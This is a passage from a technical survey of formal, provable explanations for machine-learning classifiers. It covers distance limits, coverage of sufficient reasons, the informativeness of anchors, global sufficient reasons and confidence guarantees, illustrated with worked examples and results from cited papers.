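The largest network Boumazouza and colleagues explained, ResNet-2B, has over 100,000 weights and classifies small colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. They used a radius of 2/255, and the network had been trained to be robust at that radius. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. The main stage of FAME freed 476 pixels on average and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The full method adds a final check of individual pixels, but they report an average of only 241 freed pixels for it. That check can only free more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different images. Either way, more than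 half of the picture has to stay fixed, and each free pixel can change by less than 1% of its range.

### What each limit leaves out

A radius of 0.05 is small for a handwritten digit. The average FAME explanation for the fully connected MNIST network leaves 559 of 784 pixels free, but a blank pixel can only turn faintly grey, so no new pen stroke can appear. Most people told that the free pixels don't matter would imagine larger changes than the guarantee covers.

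For binary features, we can measure distance by counting the features that change. In the 21-feature example, {a} guarantees the output for every matching input with fewer than twenty changed features, because at least one t is still 0. That covers all but one of the 1,048,576 matching inputs. If we allow twenty changes, {a} no longer guarantees the output, and we have to add one of the t's.

The result changes if distance means the largest change in any one feature. A radius below 1 then lets no binary feature change, so even the empty set passes. A radius of 1 allows every input, and {a} fails.

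An input can be far from the explained one and still be common. In the earlier variant where twenty machines share one power supply, the counterexample to {a} is as far from the explained input as any input with a = 1 can be, yet it occurs in half of all such cases. A distance limit of nineteen would exclude it, but a correct domain constraint would keep it, because such a constraint excludes only inputs that can't occur.

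Constraints can exclude inputs that are close to the one being explained. In Gorji and Rubin's example, they exclude (1, 0), which differs from the explained input in a single feature, so one data-entry error could produce it. A distance-restricted explanation with a radius of one changed feature would have to cover that input.

The better choice depends on what the explanation is for. A bank that wants to apply it to other applicants needs a domain constraint, because two applicants can share the fixed values and still differ widely in everything else. A distance limit is better for an engineer who worries about small errors in one measurement, and it also covers nearby inputs that break the usual rules. A proof can use both limits, but it then covers only inputs that satisfy both.

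With either kind of limit, anyone who knows the rules, or the explained input and the radius, can check whether the guarantee covers a new input before running the model. A δ-sufficient reason with a precision of 0.95 doesn't allow this check, because a matching input might be one of the exceptions and the explanation doesn't identify them.

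## How much of the model's behaviour does one reason settle?

Proving that a reason is sufficient establishes the model's prediction only for inputs that match the reason. These inputs can make up half the input space or almost none of it, so one valid reason can cover far more of the model's behaviour than another.

### Counting the inputs

In the 21-feature example, a = 1 and t1 = 0 guarantee output 1 on a quarter of the input space. This guarantee doesn't cover the other three quarters, where some inputs have output 1 and others 0.

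Describing the whole model takes 22 minimal reasons. Twenty are for output 1, each combining a = 1 with a different t equal to 0. The other two are for output 0, and they are a = 0 by itself and all twenty t's equal to 1. We can't leave any of them out, because each is the only minimal reason for the output on some input. For example, if a = 1 and t5 is the only t equal to 0, the only minimal reason for the output is {a, t5}.

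The twenty reasons for output 1 overlap heavily. The first covers a quarter of the input space, the next adds an eighth, and the last adds a single input. Any ten of them cover 99.9% of the inputs with output 1.

With binary features and uniform inputs, each extra feature in a reason halves its coverage, so minimal reasons for the same decision can have very different coverage. For the input with a = 0 and every t equal to 1, one minimal reason is {a}, which covers half the space. The other consists of all twenty t's and covers only two inputs. The deletion algorithm returns the second if it tries to drop the feature a first. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, note that a classifier with d features can have one minimal reason of size 1 and others of size d − 1.

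These figures depend on the distribution of inputs. If the t's all record failures of a shared power supply that is down half the time, the twenty-feature reason covers half of all cases instead of one in a million.

A complete list of reasons is impractical for models that need long ones. If every reason fixes at least 30 yes-or-no features, each covers at most about a billionth of the input space, so covering the whole space takes more than a billion reasons.

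### Making one reason cover more

A reason that fixes a continuous feature to an exact value usually has zero coverage. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) starts from a proved reason and widens each fixed value to the largest set of values for which the guarantee still holds. In one example, a single value becomes the range 3.4 to 6.6. If the set grows to include every value the feature can take, the feature is removed from the reason.

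How far one feature's range can widen depends on the ranges of the others. In the two-input network from earlier, x1 ranges from 0 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.5, and the first class wins exactly when x1 is greater than x2. For the input x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.3, the rule "x1 is at least c and x2 is below c" is valid for any c above 0.3 and up to 0.5. The rule covers a rectangle with sides 0.7 − c and c − 0.2, and the whole input space has area 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If inputs are uniformly distributed, the rule therefore covers (0.7 − c)(c − 0.2)/0.21 of them, which is 25% with c = 0.35 and 30% with c = 0.45. Neither version can widen further without including an input where the first class does not win.

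Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, look for the valid rule with the highest coverage. They argue that a person who gets only one explanation should get the one that applies most broadly, since it is the most likely to seem sensible. In the two-input network, that rule has c = 0.45, halfway between 0.2 and 0.7, which makes the rectangle as large as possible. The rule covers 30% of the input space, while the network predicts the first class on 50%, so even the rule with the highest coverage misses about 40% of the inputs with the same label. No rectangle can cover all of those inputs because the boundary between the classes is slanted.

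### All the reasons for one decision

Together, the minimal reasons for a decision cover more inputs than any one of them alone. Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason as the statement that at least one minimal reason holds. Greg's complete reason for admission is that he passed the exam and either has applied before or has work experience. Six of the 16 possible applicants satisfy it, while each of his minimal reasons covers only four. The classifier admits those six and one more, Susan.

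Darwiche and Hirth prove that another input can get the same label without satisfying the complete reason only if none of that input's own reasons apply to the explained input. For example, Susan's only reason includes good grades, which Greg doesn't have.

Coverage still depends on which decision we explain. In the 21-feature example, if a = 1 and every t is 0, the complete reason is "a = 1 and at least one t is 0", which covers every input with output 1. If t1 is the only t equal to 0, the complete reason is "a = 1 and t1 = 0", which covers half as many inputs.

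Knowing all the minimal reasons also settles the label of some inputs that match none of them. If a yes-or-no feature appears in every minimal reason, changing it alone changes the label. In the 21-feature example, feature a has this property for every input with output 1. This guarantee covers only one change at a time. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that outputs 1 when Z is 1 and X equals Y. When X, Y and Z are all 1, the only minimal reason contains all three, so changing X or Y alone changes the output, but changing both leaves the output at 1.

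### How many features a typical decision needs

Computer scientists also measure models by the size of the smallest reason for each input. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) uses the worst case, which is the largest of these sizes over all inputs. Blanc and colleagues use the average over uniformly random inputs.

The worst case and the average can be far apart. In the 21-feature example, one feature is enough when a = 0, and two are enough when a = 1 and at least one t is 0. Only the input with all features at 1 needs twenty, so the worst case is 20 but the average is about 1.50001.

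Blanc and colleagues use the average to bound the size of explanations that tolerate a small error rate. Their algorithm treats each explanation as a path through a decision tree that approximates the model. The whole tree may be too large to build, so the algorithm computes only the path followed by the input being explained. For most inputs, the explanation's size is at most polynomial in the average and in one over the allowed error rates.

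Because all the paths belong to one tree, the explanations fit together and reveal something about the model's overall structure. However, a path can be longer than necessary. For the 21-feature model, a tree could test a, then t1, then t2, and so on. The paths to its 22 leaves would cover the whole space without overlapping. But if t20 is the only t equal to 0, the path fixes all 21 features when two would be enough.

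### What someone learns from an explanation

Coverage takes no account of what the recipient already knew. Günther and colleagues do take account of it. They start with a class F of functions that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. She then learns the model's prediction on an input x0, which leaves

F_predict = all g in F with g(x0) = f(x0).

Next she receives an explanation, which leaves

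F_explain = all g in F_predict for which that explanation is also valid.

If F_explain is smaller than F_predict, the explanation has ruled out some models, but this may not be useful. Suppose F contains decision trees of depth 3, and the explanation is the gradient at x0, which measures how steeply the score changes there. A tree is flat except at its splits, so the gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient rules out only trees with a split exactly at x0, and moving such a split slightly gives a tree with the same predictions on any sample the user is likely to see.

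Günther and colleagues therefore require more of an informative explanation. They draw a random sample of n inputs and consider all the ways that functions in F_predict could label it. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, there is at least one of these labellings that no function in F_explain can produce. Otherwise, it is uninformative.

Their theorem about anchors assumes that the features are real numbers and the data have a positive density everywhere:

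| Trees the user considers possible | Precision of the anchor | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Any depth | strictly between 0 and 1 | no |
| Any depth | exactly 1 | yes |
| Depth at most K | any | yes |

To prove the negative result, they take any sample and any labels for it that agree with the prediction at x0, and build a tree that has those labels and makes the anchor valid. For an anchor with precision 0.95 and 1,000 sampled inputs that all match it, the construction can go like this:

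1. Suppose we want all 1,000 inputs to have the opposite label from x0.
2. Put a tiny box around each one, small enough to hold 0.005% of the anchor's probability and to leave out x0.
3. Give the opposite label inside the boxes and x0's label everywhere else the anchor applies.

The boxes hold 5% of the probability, so the precision is exactly 0.95. If fewer sampled inputs need the opposite label, we add another region with that label to bring the total to 5%. A tree of unlimited depth can have as many small boxes as we like.

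If the precision is 1, there is no 5% allowance for other labels. A sampled input that falls in the anchor's region has x0's label with probability 1, which rules out any tree that labels it differently.

The construction also fails when the tree's depth is limited, because each box uses up some of the splits. Suppose the input is a single number, uniform between 0 and 1, and the user knows that the tree has only one split. The model labels 0.5 as 1, and an anchor that covers the whole range has precision 0.9. The other label must then cover either the inputs below 0.1 or those above 0.9. The user can conclude that every input between 0.1 and 0.9 has label 1, even though the anchor is imperfect.

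### How far the theorem reaches

An anchor with precision 0.95 still has some value despite the negative result. The proof builds the tree to fit a sample that has already been chosen, whereas in practice the model is fixed before new inputs arrive. If those inputs come from the distribution that defines the precision, each one that matches the anchor gets the anchor's label with probability 0.95, however deep the tree is. The chance that 1,000 independent matching inputs all get a different label is 0.05^1000. The theorem shows only that the user can't rule out any pattern of labels with certainty. Günther and colleagues mention high-probability arguments as future work for the case where a user has many explanations.

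An applicant still needs certainty to refute an explanation, and more anchors don't provide it. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of imperfect anchors remains uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, provided the anchors don't overlap.

The guarantee for perfect anchors is also limited. It does not cover null sets, and a user needs a proof or other knowledge of the model to know that an anchor is perfect.

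A proved sufficient reason can still be uninformative. Suppose it fixes an applicant's income at one exact value, and income has a continuous distribution. The probability that a random sample contains a matching input is then zero. If the user thinks a tree of any depth is possible, she can't extend the reason to even slightly different incomes, because the tree could split between the two values. The reason becomes informative if it instead states a proved interval of incomes with positive probability, as an inflated explanation can.

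"Informative" is also a weak requirement. A perfect anchor that covers one input in a billion satisfies it, because a sample might include one of those inputs. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their definition doesn't measure how much information there is or show how to extract it. They also restrict their results to tabular data.

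How much one reason settles depends largely on what the user already knows. A gradient is informative if she knows only that the model is linear with a constant term, because the gradient and one prediction then determine the whole function. It is uninformative if she already knows the gradient, or if she thinks the model could be any polynomial.

The positive result applies to real tree models because their depth is limited. For example, we can rewrite a sum of 50 trees of depth 3 as a single tree of depth at most 150. But the proof uses a sample large enough to occupy every leaf, and a tree of that depth can have more than 10^45 leaves. For such a model, the theorem therefore gives no practical assurance about ordinary anchors unless the user knows more about the model. The user also has to know the depth limit, which most explanations don't state.

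### Explanations for the whole model

Some explanations are meant to describe the whole model. Bassan and colleagues define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is sufficient for every input when fixed at that input's values. In the 21-feature example, the set must include all 21 features, because each of them changes the output on some input. In general, a global sufficient reason can leave out a feature only if that feature is completely redundant.

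They therefore also define a global δ-sufficient reason, which averages the precision over inputs:

E[Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S)] ≥ δ, with x and z both drawn from D.

In the 21-feature example with fair coins, {a} has an average precision of about 0.999999. But its precision is only about 0.000001 for the input where every feature is 1, because nearly every other input with a = 1 has the opposite label.

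The average can also be high when S predicts poorly for a larger group. Suppose 4% of a bank's applicants are self-employed, and the features in S determine the decision for everyone else. For self-employed applicants, the decision depends on another feature, which is equally likely to lead to approval or rejection. The average is then 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98, although S predicts the decisions for self-employed applicants no better than a coin flip. However, if the average is at least 0.95, the precision can be below 0.5 for at most 10% of inputs.

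Averaging precision over all inputs has a computational advantage. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers the average, though it can lower the precision for a single input. Take the earlier function whose output is 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1 or when x3 is 0. For the input with all three features at 1, adding x3 to {x1} lowers the precision from 3/4 to 1/2, but the average over all eight inputs rises from 0.5625 to 0.875.

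Deleting features one at a time therefore works again, and for distributions taken from a fixed dataset it finds a minimal global δ-sufficient reason in polynomial time for any model, including neural networks. Finding a minimal δ-sufficient reason for a single input remains NP-hard for these models. The evidence so far is mathematical. Yang (2026) notes in *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation* that nobody had tested these global reasons empirically, and sets out a plan to do so.

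#### Conditions that guarantee a label

A global sufficient reason in this sense lists the features that matter, but not which values lead to which label. *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2026) uses the same name for a condition that guarantees a particular label on every input that satisfies it. These conditions can compare features with each other as well as with fixed values.

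In one example, a bank always approves a loan if the applicant has stable employment and the answers to "has existing debt" and "has a good credit history" are the same, whether both are yes or both are no. With four yes-or-no features, this reason covers 4 of the 16 possible applicants. If a reason could only fix features to exact values, it would take two reasons to cover the same applicants, two each.

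Calautti and colleagues look for maximal conditions, which no valid condition improves on. A condition is maximal under one definition if no valid condition covers a larger number of inputs, and under the other if no valid condition covers all the same inputs and more.

Even a maximal condition can leave out much of the model's behaviour. Each comparison added to a condition halves the set of inputs it covers, leaves the set unchanged or empties it, so a condition covers either a power of two inputs or none. In the 21-feature example, 1,048,575 inputs have output 1, one fewer than 2^20, because "a = 1" has a single counterexample. The largest valid condition therefore covers 2^19 of them, about half. Without the counterexample, "a = 1" would be valid and cover all 2^20.

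Comparing features also makes a reason harder to check. In a decision diagram that tests each feature at most once along a path, checking that a reason with fixed values is valid is easy, because we only need to look for a path that is consistent with those values and leads to the other label. Calautti and colleagues prove that if the condition can compare features, checking that it is valid is coNP-complete for such diagrams, as it is for neural networks. Checking that a condition is maximal in the second sense is Π2P-complete for both. For a perceptron, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold, checking validity remains easy.

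### The same label with less confidence

A sufficient reason guarantees only the label, even for inputs that match it. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) examines how the model's confidence can vary among those inputs, computing confidence by converting the model's score into a number between 0 and 1. For one person in the Adult data, a boosted-tree model predicted the positive class with confidence 0.98. A minimal reason with five features guaranteed that class, but a matching input could have a confidence as low as 0.51.

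They find this lowest value with a solver that minimises the score over all matching inputs, or maximises it if the prediction is the negative class. To guarantee a minimum score as well as the label, their algorithm deletes features one at a time, as usual, but keeps a feature if dropping it would let the score of some matching input fall below a chosen level. This level can't be higher than the explained input's own score, because that input always matches.

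The table gives their averages for 100 positive predictions per dataset. The reasons in the last two columns had to guarantee at least 75% of the explained input's score, measured before the score is converted into a confidence.

| Dataset | Confidence of explained input | Guaranteed by ordinary reason | Features | Guaranteed by stricter reason | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
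| Adult | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.9 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
| Mushroom | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 0.99 | 8.0 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.3 | 0.89 | 19.1 |

The figures for ordinary reasons are low because the deletion algorithm keeps dropping features as long as the worst matching input stays on the right side of the threshold. Some of those worst cases may be combinations of values that never occur. The stricter reasons were longer on average, but for 1% to 34% of the predictions, depending on the dataset and class, Chagas and colleagues found another reason of the same size as the ordinary one that guaranteed a higher confidence.

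A guaranteed score above the threshold has a second use: it leaves a margin for the rounding errors that can undermine a proof.
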